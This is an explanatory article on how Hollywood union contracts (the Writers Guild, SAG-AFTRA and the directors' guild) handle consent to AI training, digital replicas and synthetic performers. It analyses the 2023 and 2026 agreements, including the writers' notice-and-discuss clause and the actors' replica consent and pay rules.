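# Union Contracts as a Model for Consent to AI Training

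## How a union contract can create consent to AI training

A union contract, or collective bargaining agreement, sets minimum terms between a trade union and one or more employers for everyone who does a certain kind of work. Unions in film, television, music and journalism have long used these contracts to fix pay and working conditions. Since the Hollywood strikes of 2023, they have also used them to limit what companies may do with members' work, voices and faces using generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request. By 2026, the American unions of screenwriters, screen actors and directors all had AI terms in their main agreements. The law firm Jackson Lewis, in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, found that the actors had focused on voices, likenesses and artificial performers, and the writers on what happens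 when a studio licenses scripts to an AI company.

The two unions were bargaining over different technical acts, and permission for one of these acts need not cover another.

### Training, replicas and outputs

Training adjusts an AI model's internal numbers using a body of examples so that the model can produce similar material. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), developers first collect the examples by downloading web pages and videos with automated tools, licensing archives from publishers, and in some cases taking whole books from pirate libraries. They then filter out unwanted items, strip clutter from the rest (sometimes including the name of the author or owner), and merge everything into one dataset. Each step makes copies, and major developers often keep the finished datasets for later projects.

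The model is a mathematical function that can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software feeds it a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training raises the probability that the model gives to "people" after the words "There are few". After many rounds, the model can write fluent text. Much the same procedure works for pictures, sound and video.

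How much of any one work survives in a model's weights is disputed. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Office that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes and its training images around 80,000 gigabytes, so the model cannot contain them all. But researchers found that one language model had memorised at least 1% of a dataset of more than 200 million documents. In the Office's view, copying a model's weights infringes copyright only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from a particular work. Most works probably leave no identifiable trace, which will matter a good deal when a creator wants to withdraw permission.

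Training also usually happens in stages. A developer can stop, then continue with different data or a different aim, and another company can take over. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make models of their own. A contract that mentions "training" without further detail leaves open whether the permission extends to others who later obtain the weights.

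A digital replica is a computer-made version of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness that can produce new performances. Making one may well involve training, since developers can tune a general model on recordings or pictures of one person. Listeners, or at least the producer's records, must be able to connect a replica to that person, whereas a general speech model trained on thousands of voices may be unable to reproduce any of them. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, "Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1"* (2024), concluded that existing American law does not sufficiently protect people from unauthorised replicas and asked Congress for a new federal right. It declined to recommend that the right cover artistic style.

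An output is what a finished model or replica produces for a user. The person or company that controls outputs may have had no part in the training. Companies such as OpenAI keep their models on their own servers and can filter requests and results, but anyone can download an openly released model and run it without those filters. Some systems also fetch articles from the web when answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so an output can draw on a work that was never in the training data. Training on many actors can also produce a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that looks or sounds human but is not recognisable as any real person. A clause that covers only replicas would not cover that character.

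One American lawsuit involves all three acts. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that Lovo, a text-to-speech company, had misled them about the use of their voices and had sold AI clones of them. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), the federal judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, a stage at which a court asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), he dismissed the copyright claim about training because the actors had not alleged enough about how it took place, but he allowed them to try again. The copyright claim about the cloned speech had a more basic defect, because copyright protects the original recording, not new recordings that merely imitate the voice. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows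 claims to ROP* (2025) reports that the claims that went forward included those under New York's publicity and consumer-protection laws and the claim for breach of contract.

### Why copyright often gives the worker no veto

Copyright may not let creators refuse AI training. The Copyright Office considers that assembling a training dataset from protected works involves copying, a right that normally belongs to the copyright owner. But US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, and in May 2025 dozens of AI lawsuits were testing how far fair use extends. Some other jurisdictions have passed opt-out laws, which allow training unless the rights holder objects.

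Many people in film and television never reach this question because they do not own the copyright. Normally, the person who creates a work is its author and first owner. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* describes two exceptions. If an employee creates the work as part of the job, the employer counts as the author. The party that commissions a work counts as its author if the work falls into one of nine categories and all parties sign a document agreeing that it is "made for hire". The categories include "part of a motion picture or other audiovisual work", translations and contributions to a periodical. They do not include stand-alone sound recordings, so a freelance narrator may be better placed than a film actor until she signs her rights away. The creator of a work made for hire also has no statutory right to end a transfer of copyright after a period of years.

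Copyright will usually give actors no say when a studio licenses a film for AI training. In *Garcia v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected Cindy Lee Garcia's claim to copyright in her five-second performance in the film *Innocence of Muslims*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the Copyright Office had already refused her claim under a longstanding practice of not accepting actors' claims to performances within a film.

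The rule that the studio owns everything has limits. Victor Miller wrote the screenplay of *Friday the 13th* in 1979, at home on his own typewriter, under a standard form contract from the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union. Almost forty years later he gave notice to take his copyright back. The production company argued that he had been an employee and the script a work made for hire, because he belonged to the union and the company had signed the union contract. In *Horror Inc. v. Miller*, Judge Susan Carney (2021) rejected this argument for the Second Circuit, because copyright law has its own test of who is an employee and Miller was an independent contractor under that test. A writer can therefore be covered by a union contract and still own the script. I would not rely much on this, though, because a studio that commissions a screenplay can secure ownership with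 one signed sentence.

### How a union contract works

A single performer can ask for an AI clause in the terms of employment, but a studio can usually hire someone else. A union bargains for all the performers at once, and American labour law gives it the standing to do so. Under the National Labor Relations Act (text on govinfo), when a majority of employees in a bargaining unit choose a representative, it becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit. The contract also covers people who voted against the union or never joined it. The employer may not bypass the union and bargain with employees directly, although entertainment contracts commonly allow individual deals above the minimum. Miller's form, for example, allowed him any terms no worse than the WGA's.

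The employer has to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects, but it does not have to accept the union's proposals. If bargaining reaches a genuine deadlock, or impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect, according to *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the Act. A union that wants a ban on AI training therefore cannot get one simply by refusing to sign anything else. It has to offer something in exchange or be willing to strike.

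It is open to argument whether AI training is a mandatory subject of bargaining. Hugh Reynolds's *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* recounts that SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, took the position in January 2023 that simulating an actor's performance, voice or likeness is a mandatory subject. A studio could answer that licensing its old films to an AI company is a business decision, closer to subcontracting, that it may make without bargaining. Even then, it might have to bargain over the effects on its employees.

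Once negotiators reach a tentative deal, members usually vote on whether to ratify it, which makes it binding. The only companies it binds are those that have signed it, called signatories. Employers can sign one by one or bargain through an association, as the big Hollywood studios do through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. Unions get more companies to sign by controlling where their members work. Under the rule described in SAG-AFTRA's *What is Global Rule One?*, a member who works for a non-signatory in a field covered by the union's national contracts risks a fine or expulsion. AI companies can sign too. SAG-AFTRA announced in early 2024 that Replica Studios, an Australian AI voice company, had done so.

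While the contract runs, neither side may change it without the other's agreement. Disputes typically go to grievance arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides whether someone broke the contract and orders a remedy. The union also has a legal right to information relevant to its work as representative. An employer that withholds it commits an unfair labour practice, according to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, so a union may be able to use this right to learn what a studio has licensed.

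In return, unions commonly promise not to strike during the contract. According to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, an employer may dismiss workers who break that promise, unless they are protesting certain unfair labour practices. Even without an express promise, a strike can breach a contract that makes arbitration the only way to settle the dispute. This is awkward for AI, which can change a lot during a contract. The writers' 2023 contract ran until May 2026, and an employer may refuse even to discuss changes to a contract in force. Some unions have responded by writing regular meetings on AI into their contracts, but they enter those meetings without the threat of a strike.

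### Three kinds of permission

Permission for AI training can come from three sources, though people often speak of consent as one person's decision.

An individual can consent for herself, as when an actor signs a form that allows a studio to scan her face. This is consent in the ordinary sense, and its quality depends on whether she could have refused. During the 2023 talks Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, objected to studios seeking replica rights for a whole franchise on an actor's first day of work. Reynolds quotes him calling this "fictional consent".

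A union can negotiate terms for AI training that cover everyone in the bargaining unit, including non-members. The contract can forbid training outright, require the company to ask each performer, set a price, or include a notice-and-discuss clause, under which the company must tell the union about a training licence and meet about it on request but need not obtain consent or pay. Because the majority's vote binds the minority, the union's agreement is not quite the same as each person's consent. A contract can combine the two by setting the conditions under which an individual may consent.

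A collecting society, finally, can issue a collective licence, which covers the works of many rights holders, and share out the fees. It can license only the rights that songwriters, authors or publishers place with it, so it has nothing to license for a screenwriter whose studio owns the script. A union's power comes from the work relationship, so it can bargain over material its members never owned, but it can do little for a creator who has no employer.

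### Five questions to ask of any agreement

These agreements use such different vocabulary that comparing them clause by clause requires a fixed set of questions. A hypothetical case illustrates each question. Dana, a voice actor, spends a day recording the part of a robot for an animated series. The producer has signed the union contract, which includes a few simple AI terms.

1. Whom does the contract bind? It binds the producer, and it protects Dana whether or not she has joined the union. It does not bind the software company to which the producer sends her recordings.
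2. Which act needs permission? The producer needs Dana's written consent to build a replica of the robot voice. To license the recordings for training, it need only notify the union. No term covers a new synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular.
3. What does the company pay? Dana gets a day's fee whenever the replica does what would have been a day's work. For the training licence she gets nothing, unless the union wins a payment in the talks that follow the notice.
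4. How does permission end? Her consent to the replica lasts for one season, after which the producer must delete it. If the software company has already trained a model on the recordings, deleting the replica does not change that model's weights.
5. How does anyone find a breach, and what remedy follows? A year later a friend hears the robot in an advertisement. The union asks the producer for its licensing records and takes the case to an arbitrator, who can order the producer to pay Dana. The advertiser and the software company never signed the contract, and the arbitrator cannot order them to do anything.

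## Screenwriters: notice when scripts are licensed for training

The Writers Guild's main contract with the studios is the Minimum Basic Agreement, or MBA. Copyright seldom lets a screenwriter veto AI training on her scripts, so her say over it depends largely on this contract.

### What the guild won in 2023

In 2023 the guild initially demanded a rule that material covered by its contract "can't be used to train AI", according to the law firm McGuireWoods. After a 148-day strike, the studios instead accepted a new Article 72, which deals mostly with scripts that AI has written. Under the article, published in the WGA's (2023) memorandum of agreement, a company that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite must pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI draft does not reduce her credit either,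 so the company gains little by having AI write the first draft. The company must also tell her that the draft came from AI, and it cannot require her to use a program such as ChatGPT to write.

On training, Article 72 only reserves rights. Under paragraph F, each side keeps every right that the article does not expressly address. The paragraph gives the example of a writer with reserved rights under Article 16.B, which covers the rights that some television writers keep in stories they originate. She, or the guild on her behalf, may still argue that training on her script falls within those rights. The Authors Guild, which represents book authors, described this as a right to make the argument for "any writer", which is wider than the example, though the general reservation may support it. The studios kept their rights too, and Fortune (2023) reported that nothing in the deal stopped a studio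 from training AI on scripts it owned and that the guild left that question to the courts.

Paragraph G required each company to meet with the guild at least twice a year, on request and subject to confidentiality agreements, to discuss the company's use of generative AI "in motion picture development and production". Read narrowly, that phrase doesn't cover selling scripts to an AI developer, so a studio could have sold them without mentioning it at these meetings.

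### The six conditions of paragraph G.2

The guild asked for payment for AI training in its 2026 contract talks. John August, who co-chaired its negotiating committee, said that "there has to be some payment for training and AI outputs", according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. The deal reached on 4 April, after three weeks of talks, includes no such payment and covers 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026) adds a paragraph G.2 to Article 72. Under this paragraph, a company must give the guild written notice of a training licence only if the licence meets six conditions.

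1. The company "grants a license". The duty begins with the grant, so a studio can sign first and write to the guild afterwards. G.2 has no deadline in days.
2. The licence goes to a "non-affiliated third party". Paragraph G has no definition of affiliation.
3. The licence provides for compensation to the company. A free licence does not count. Payment in shares or computing services probably does, though a studio could dispute it.
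4. The licence covers "literary material covered by this Agreement", which means written work such as stories and screenplays.
5. The licensee will use the material to train a generative AI system that is public-facing and commercially available. This leaves out private tools and perhaps research models that nobody sells. It also leaves out a licence that only lets a chatbot look up scripts when it answers, because that is not training.
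6. The purpose is to create new outputs. A system that only detects plagiarism would not qualify.

The fourth condition raises two difficulties, the first of which concerns finished films. The guild's summary of the deal describes the new requirement as applying when companies license "writers' scripts or the produced projects based on those scripts", but G.2 does not mention produced projects. Developers of video models want footage, and a studio could license films to them without handing over any screenplays. The guild can argue that a film embodies its script, since the actors speak the dialogue, while a studio can answer that "literary material" has always meant writing. According to the summary, the memorandum controls if the two conflict. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*, on the guild's website, still gave the wider description in November 2026. An arbitrator might treat the summary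 as evidence of what the guild thought it had agreed to, but that would not prove that the studios thought the same.

It is also unclear whether "this Agreement" covers scripts written under earlier contracts, and most scripts that a studio could license date from before May 2026. Elsewhere, Article 72 uses the phrase "under this or any prior MBA", but G.2 does not. A studio could also point to Article 2 of the contract, which limits new terms on minimum pay and rights in material to recent work. The guild could fairly reply that a duty to send a notice is neither a pay term nor a transfer of rights, and that it would be strange for the parties to agree a clause on script licensing that excluded nearly every existing script. Clearer wording in G.2 would have avoided the argument.

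### What "meet to discuss" requires

Once the guild has notice, it can ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The same paragraph uses "compensation" for what the studio receives, so "remuneration" most naturally refers to pay for writers. The words "if any" allow for writers to receive no pay.

The company must attend the talks and be willing to discuss pay. G.2 does not require it to make an offer, show the guild the licence, or wait until the talks end before acting on it. This is weaker than the ordinary duty to bargain, but more than the guild could otherwise have insisted on mid-contract. WGA West's page has a looser version, in which companies must give the guild "written notice, including any remuneration for writers", which a reader could take to mean that the notice must come with a payment.

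It is still unclear whether the guild could demand real bargaining under general labour law. The 2023 version of paragraph G preserved the guild's rights under the National Labor Relations Act, including its right to relevant information. The 2026 version also preserves the companies' rights. So the argument over whether AI training is a mandatory subject of bargaining continues, and a studio can now also argue that G.2 already settles pay.

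Secrecy may limit what writers learn. Meetings about a licence are subject to "appropriate confidentiality agreements", which G.2 does not define. The MBA has a precedent in a side letter on streaming data, which the 2026 deal renewed. Under that letter, no more than six guild representatives may see a service's viewing figures, and they may give members only industry-wide totals. Under similar terms, a writer might never find out that an AI company had licensed her script, because G.2 requires notice only to the guild.

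A screenwriter cannot withdraw permission, because nobody asked for it, and the guild cannot end a licence it dislikes. If a company fails to send the notice, the guild can start a grievance. An arbitrator could presumably order the company to disclose the licence and hold the meeting, but would struggle to award damages, because the meeting is only to discuss payment and might not have led to any.

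### Five situations

If a studio trains its own model on scripts it owns, G.2 does not apply, because there is no licence and no third party. The guild can raise the matter at the twice-yearly meetings and request information. As of March 2026, August did not think studios were training models this way. He told The Hollywood Reporter that they were "not ingesting our scripts to generate materials to replace us", in remarks that The A.V. Club quoted.

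A licence to an affiliate also requires no notice, even if the result is a paid public product. This is a serious gap because two of the signatories, Amazon Studios and Apple Development, belong to technology companies that build AI models. Amazon's studio could license its scripts to Amazon's AI business without notifying the guild. The affiliation would not be hard to show, because the side letter on streaming data already treats Prime Video and Apple TV+ as services "related" to or "affiliated" with the producers.

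Hollywood has already seen a deal for a custom model. In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind the *John Wick* films, agreed to let the video-AI company Runway train a model on its film and television library for the studio's own use. The deal predates G.2, but the same deal today would probably fall outside it too, since a model that only Lionsgate can use is not public-facing. This exemption has some logic, because the studio is not selling writers' work to the public in a new form, but a private model can still be used for work that people would have done.

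In June 2026 Lionsgate became a part-owner of Runway and planned to make AI-generated short films from its franchises, according to Chitwood (2026) in *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*. If Runway now wanted the library for its public models, Lionsgate might argue that the two companies were affiliated. A small shareholding does not normally make one company the affiliate of another, but G.2 sets no threshold for affiliation.

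The clause doesn't cover developers who scrape scripts without a licence, since the studio has granted them nothing. In these cases the guild depends on the studios to sue. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work. It has also tried to help writers directly. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* endorses the TRAIN Act, a bill that would let rights holders, including writers with separated rights, subpoena a developer's training records. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 WGA East began offering its members Cloak, a program that makes a script unreadable to most AI models but not to people.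 Cloak may protect a draft that a writer sends to producers, but not a script that has already leaked onto the web.

The parties wrote G.2 for only one situation, the paid public licence. If a studio sells an unrelated AI company the right to train the company's public chatbot on 500 new screenplays, the studio must write to the guild and, if the guild asks, meet with it. The studio can then decline to pay the writers anything, and the licence continues.

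### Has any licence triggered the clause?

No studio deal announced between May and early December 2026 clearly meets all six conditions. The closest was CNN's agreement to let Google train AI on its content for payment, which Keys (2026) reported in October in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*. That is a training licence in the ordinary sense, but CNN's journalism is unlikely to count as literary material under the MBA.

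The film industry's deals have taken other forms. Knapp (2026), in *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership*, described a research partnership between Google and the independent studio A24 to develop filmmaking tools. According to Chen (2026), in *ByteDance and Hollywood reach copyright pact for AI video and image tools*, the Motion Picture Association, the studios' lobbying group, agreed with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, on copyright safeguards for ByteDance's video and image models.

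Google's talks with studios might lead to a deal closer to the kind that would require notice. The trade site MediaPost, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the right to generate AI content from a single copyrighted character could cost around $40 million. A licence of this kind covers outputs. If the contract had no terms on training, or if the studio supplied drawings and footage but no scripts, the studio could argue that it owed the guild no notice, although the character may well have originated in a writer's script.

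Pressure on studios to license may grow. In August the investment firm Anson Funds pressed Lionsgate to sell itself or prove that it was not a casualty of AI. *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* (Dina, 2026) presented the studio's 20,000-title library as either the problem or the solution. WGA West's page, updated on 13 November, lists the guild's court briefs, letters and endorsements on AI but no notice of a licence, though a studio may already have sent the guild one privately.

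### Why the studios would not pay

August accepted that the companies hold the copyright in the scripts and based his argument on how the MBA works. When a studio earns more money by reusing a film, for example by selling it abroad, the writer gets a further payment called a residual. August said a training licence is another such reuse. The contract already sets some residuals as a share of revenue, such as 1.2% for certain sales to foreign television. The parties never agreed a rate for AI, but at 1.2% a $40 million licence would yield $480,000 for the writers.

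The studios replied that licensing to AI companies was not yet a real source of income to share. According to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*, their negotiators cited the collapse of a deal involving Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel told TheWrap he doubted that studios would make another big licensing deal until they were sure of their legal position, since courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. If training turns out to be lawful without permission, developers will have much less reason to buy licences.

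This explains why the studios did not expect much money, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a percentage, since they would owe writers little if licensing earned little. They more likely did not want to fix the writers' share before they knew what the rights were worth. They had made a similar argument in 2023, when, Fortune reported, they said it was too early to deal with AI and preferred to wait until 2026. August told a reporter, in a story that ArcaMax syndicated, that the guild would be sceptical if it heard this again, given how DVDs and the internet had changed writers' pay.

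The guild nevertheless had a more urgent priority, its health fund, which was running down after a sharp fall in television writing jobs. The deal is projected to bring the fund at least $321 million, of which $280 million is new money from the companies. In return, the studios got a four-year contract instead of the usual three. TheWrap reported that the licensing demand stalled quickly in the talks.

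Instead, the guild mainly got information. It presents the notice as an addition to its 2023 protections that lets it bring up writers' pay whenever a licence appears. If studios start selling scripts, the guild should at least enter the 2030 talks knowing something about the deals, and G.2 already names remuneration as a proper subject for discussion. But it has agreed to four years without a price, and the market could take shape well before 2030. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says the deal made licensing "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems about right.

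### The directors' and actors' versions

The writers settled first in 2026, and the first deal in Hollywood tends to set the pattern for the others. The Directors Guild of America and SAG-AFTRA followed with similar notice-and-discuss clauses.

The important difference in wording is what the company licenses. The writers' clause refers to "literary material", which does not describe what directors and actors contribute, because their work exists mainly in the footage. Whether a licence for finished films counts is therefore a marginal dispute for writers, but it decides whether a training clause is of any use to directors and actors.

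The actors' contract requires their consent before a studio makes a digital replica of them, a protection that has no equivalent for scripts. SAG-AFTRA's contract for advertising goes beyond requiring notice of AI training and forbids it without consent.

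## Screen actors: consent for replicas and limits on synthetic performers

A studio owns the footage it shoots of an actor. It also owns any digital replica it makes from her work on a picture, according to *FAQs on AI*, SAG-AFTRA's answers to members' questions about its 2023 film and television contract. But the contract limits how the studio may use the replica. SAG-AFTRA compared the limit to an older rule that a producer must get an actor's consent, and pay her, before reusing a clip of her.

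The union won these terms in 2023 after a strike of nearly four months and added to them in a successor contract that runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Both contracts bind the major studios and streaming services and any other producer that signs.

### Two kinds of replica

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement for the earlier contract, has separate rules for two kinds of digital replica. A producer makes an employment-based digital replica in connection with a performer's job on a picture, with her physical participation, to show her in footage or sound that she did not perform. The usual example is a scan on set. An independently created digital replica gives the clear impression that a recognisable real performer is playing a character in a picture on which she has no job. An actor might have one made and license it to a producer, or a studio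 might build one from her old films.

These definitions left a gap. Suppose a producer filmed an actor for a week and then built a replica from the footage without scanning her. The replica was not independently created, because she had a job on the picture. But if "physical participation" meant taking part in making the replica, it was not employment-based either, and the producer could argue that neither set of rules applied. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) took the wider view that a replica is employment-based if the producer hired the actor to give the performance it was built from.

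The 2026 contract settles the point in the union's favour. A replica that a producer builds from the picture's own footage, without a scan, now counts as employment-based and carries all the same protections, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

### Consent to a described use

A producer must get an actor's consent before scanning her and give her at least 48 hours' notice, or notify her when it hires her if the scan is sooner than that. It must also get her consent to use the replica in new footage or sound, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The consent must stand out clearly, and she must sign or initial it separately from the rest of her contract. The producer must get her consent again for any use beyond that description.

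A producer can still refuse to hire an actor who declines a scan. When members asked about this, SAG-AFTRA replied that "the short answer is yes". It argued that producers had already been making scans a condition of work, sometimes by surprise on set, and that actors would now know before they took the job. Under the 2026 contract, a producer also needs an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan but doesn't have to volunteer it. The requirement will mostly matter in disputes, when the union can press the producer to state the reason.

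The rules for later pictures are stricter, and address the "fictional consent" that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's negotiator, complained of during the 2023 talks. A producer that wants to use an employment-based replica in a different picture must now bargain with the actor separately, and cannot get her consent when hiring her for the original. There is an exception for a named group of projects, such as a trilogy, if the producer describes the intended use in each. Even then, her consent holds only if the producer also employs her on the later picture, or if she has died before production starts. This is probably the strongest protection in the 2023 terms, because the actor can usually refuse without losing the original job.

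An actor's consent to a replica has no fixed end date. The 2023 terms do not let her withdraw consent or require the producer to delete the replica, and the changes that the Association of Talent Agents lists for 2026 add neither provision. Consent also continues after her death unless she has limited it. If she died without giving consent, the producer must ask whoever represents her rights, or the union if the producer cannot find that person. In practice, the description of the intended use limits the consent, so an actor who signs a loosely worded one may have agreed to a wide range of uses.

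### Alterations that need no consent

A producer does not need an actor's consent to use her replica in the picture she was hired for, or to digitally alter her recorded performance, if the result "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the 2023 wording, a producer could have rewritten a scene after filming it and then argued that the altered version matched the script. For example, an actor might film a scene in which her character turns down a bribe, and a rewrite a month later might have the character take the money. The 2026 contract limits "scripted" to a script that the producer gave her on or before the last day she performed the scene, so the producer can no longer rely on the rewrite.

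The 2023 contract also lists post-production changes that need no consent, including changes to make-up, timing, pitch and clarity, cuts to obtain a rating for a wider audience, and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". It exempts from the consent rule for replicas digital depictions of feats too dangerous for a person, and scenes in which nobody could recognise the performer, such as one with a masked character. An arbitrator would probably not accept that reversing a character's decision is an "adjustment in dialogue". Smaller changes, such as a new line that alters a character's motive, are harder to classify.

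Dubbing was the largest exception. Under the 2023 contract, a producer could alter an actor's lips, face and voice to fit a foreign language without the actor's consent. SAG-AFTRA explained that the exception followed its older contracts, which already permitted dubbing. The 2026 contract requires consent when a producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, but only for pictures that begin principal photography, the main period of filming, on or after 1 July 2027. The rule does not cover a series that starts filming in June 2027, even if the studio dubs it years later.

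### What the producer pays

If an employment-based replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer must estimate in good faith, using objective criteria, how many days she would have needed. It must pay her for those days at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. She also earns residuals as if she had done the work herself. For example, if a producer hires an actor for one day and her replica then performs four more days' worth of scenes, she should receive five days' pay.

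A performer gets nothing extra if her existing fee would have covered the work, or if the replica only changes a scene she has already performed. In the memorandum's example, the producer films an actor in the front seat of a car and then digitally moves the actor to the back seat. Performers on Schedule F, the contract's flat-fee terms for highly paid film actors, also get no additional payment. Time spent being scanned counts as work time, and a scan on a separate day normally earns a day's pay.

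The weakness is that the producer makes the estimate, and an actor who was never on set has little to check it against. But both sides already know how to price a day's work, so an unfair estimate is easier to challenge than an unfair share of a new kind of revenue.

Independently created replicas had weaker terms in 2023. Producers needed the performer's written consent and had to make pension and health contributions on any payment, but the contract set no minimum payment. Producers must now pay at least the day performer rate, plus residuals where a human performance would have earned them. The 2023 terms exempt uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire and docudrama, so a studio making a film about a real actor's life may not need the actor's consent.

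Background actors, who fill out crowds and streets, have parallel rules. A producer may not count their replicas toward the number of background actors the contract requires it to hire, or use a person's replica to avoid hiring that person. If it uses a background actor's replica in a principal role, it must pay the actor as a principal performer. SAG-AFTRA presented these rules as its answer to the worry that a single day's scan could replace a week of work.

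### Strikes, storage and sale

Much of what the union added in 2026 concerns replicas that producers already hold. After the 2023 deal, the union told members that a producer who had obtained consent before a strike could keep using a replica within the limits of that consent. The 2026 contract bars producers from using a replica during a strike when the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This most naturally means that consent given before the strike no longer permits such use. Studios can still make alterations that need no consent, so they can finish films they have already shot.

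SAG-AFTRA had also acknowledged that the 2023 contract had no specific terms on storing replicas, and pointed members to state privacy laws. Producers must now let only people with a legitimate business need access replicas, and must make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access, use or copying. They may not use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the picture, except to operate security equipment. They also may not use a child's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity.

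The sale of a replica raised a harder problem, because the buyer may not have signed the contract. In 2023, members asked what would happen if a company that held their replicas went bankrupt and another company bought its assets. The union replied that the buyer would still need consent for any new use, but warned that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. Under the 2026 contract, a producer that transfers ownership of a replica remains responsible for compliance with the replica terms unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to follow those terms, including the union's right to take violations to arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond to a proposed sale and may not unreasonably withhold approval.

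A studio that sells a replica to a technology company therefore has a reason to bring the buyer under the contract, since otherwise the studio will owe damages for whatever the buyer does. This is one of the few terms in these agreements that can extend a union's rules to an outsider. But producers often set up a separate company for each film, and if that company has no money, its continuing liability is worth little. The rule also refers to transfers of ownership, so a studio could argue that it does not apply to a replica the studio keeps and licenses.

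### The rule on synthetic performers

A studio could avoid asking for consent by using a synthetic character that resembles no real person. The 2023 contract required a producer to notify the union before replacing an actor in this way and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". In KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA's contract's AI language*, Crabtree-Ireland described the notice itself as valuable because the union would know when a producer was using synthetic performers. But the contract set no standard for when a producer could use one.

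The 2026 contract adds that standard. It defines such a character, called a "Synthetic", as a digital asset that a producer makes with generative AI and uses in a role for which it has hired no human. The asset must give the clear impression of a human performer without being recognisable as any real one, and no human may voice it. Producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture.

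Work by a digital replica can count as human performance under the test, so a producer must show that the Synthetic adds significant value over a replica of a real actor. This makes the test stricter, because a replica can do most things that a Synthetic can. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, Crabtree-Ireland described "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference is that the actor behind a replica has to consent and be paid.

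In a hypothetical case, the producer of a drama series about a lighthouse wants a Synthetic to play Nora, the keeper's sister. An actor would work ten days in the part and, at roughly $1,300 a day, earn about $13,000 before residuals.

The producer first has to establish whether the rule covers Nora. It does, because she looks human, resembles no real person and has an artificial voice. Hiring an actor to record her lines looks like the easiest way around the rule, since Nora would then no longer meet the definition. The producer would owe the actor for the voice work, but would avoid the value test for a part that might otherwise have employed someone for ten days on camera.

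Next, the producer notifies the union and bargains with it, following the contract's schedule. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that he expected the process, possibly including arbitration, to take about a month, so the producer would have to allow for that when booking stages and crew. The union asks why Nora has to be synthetic. The producer explains that she falls from a cliff and ages from nineteen to ninety in one continuous shot. The union replies that a replica of a real actor could do both.

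The producer might then argue that a Synthetic is cheaper and that the savings will pay for a better storm. TheWrap reported that the parties did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value". The union could answer that the test concerns value to the picture, not the producer's savings on wages. The union would have the better argument, since almost any Synthetic saves wages and the test would otherwise exclude very little. The producer would have a stronger case if Nora were an AI character within the story, one of the justifications Crabtree-Ireland said producers give for using synthetics.

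If they cannot agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and argue that the producer has broken its commitments. The arbitrator can award more than a human would have earned, so the producer might owe more than $13,000, but the summary of the deal gives no formula for the amount. The 2023 contract allowed only money as a remedy for violating the synthetic performer rule, and the Association of Talent Agents lists no change to that. An arbitrator therefore probably could not order the producer to recast Nora.

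### The fee that the studios rejected

The union had wanted a simpler rule. In March 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) described a proposed fee, nicknamed after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor. According to TheWrap, the union was expected to propose that the producer pay what a union member would have earned for the role into a compensation fund. For Nora, that would have meant $13,000, plus whatever the union had negotiated for residuals.

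Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was unacceptable because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. The studios had raised much the same objection to the writers over training licences, and both unions accepted a process for discussing each use instead of a price.

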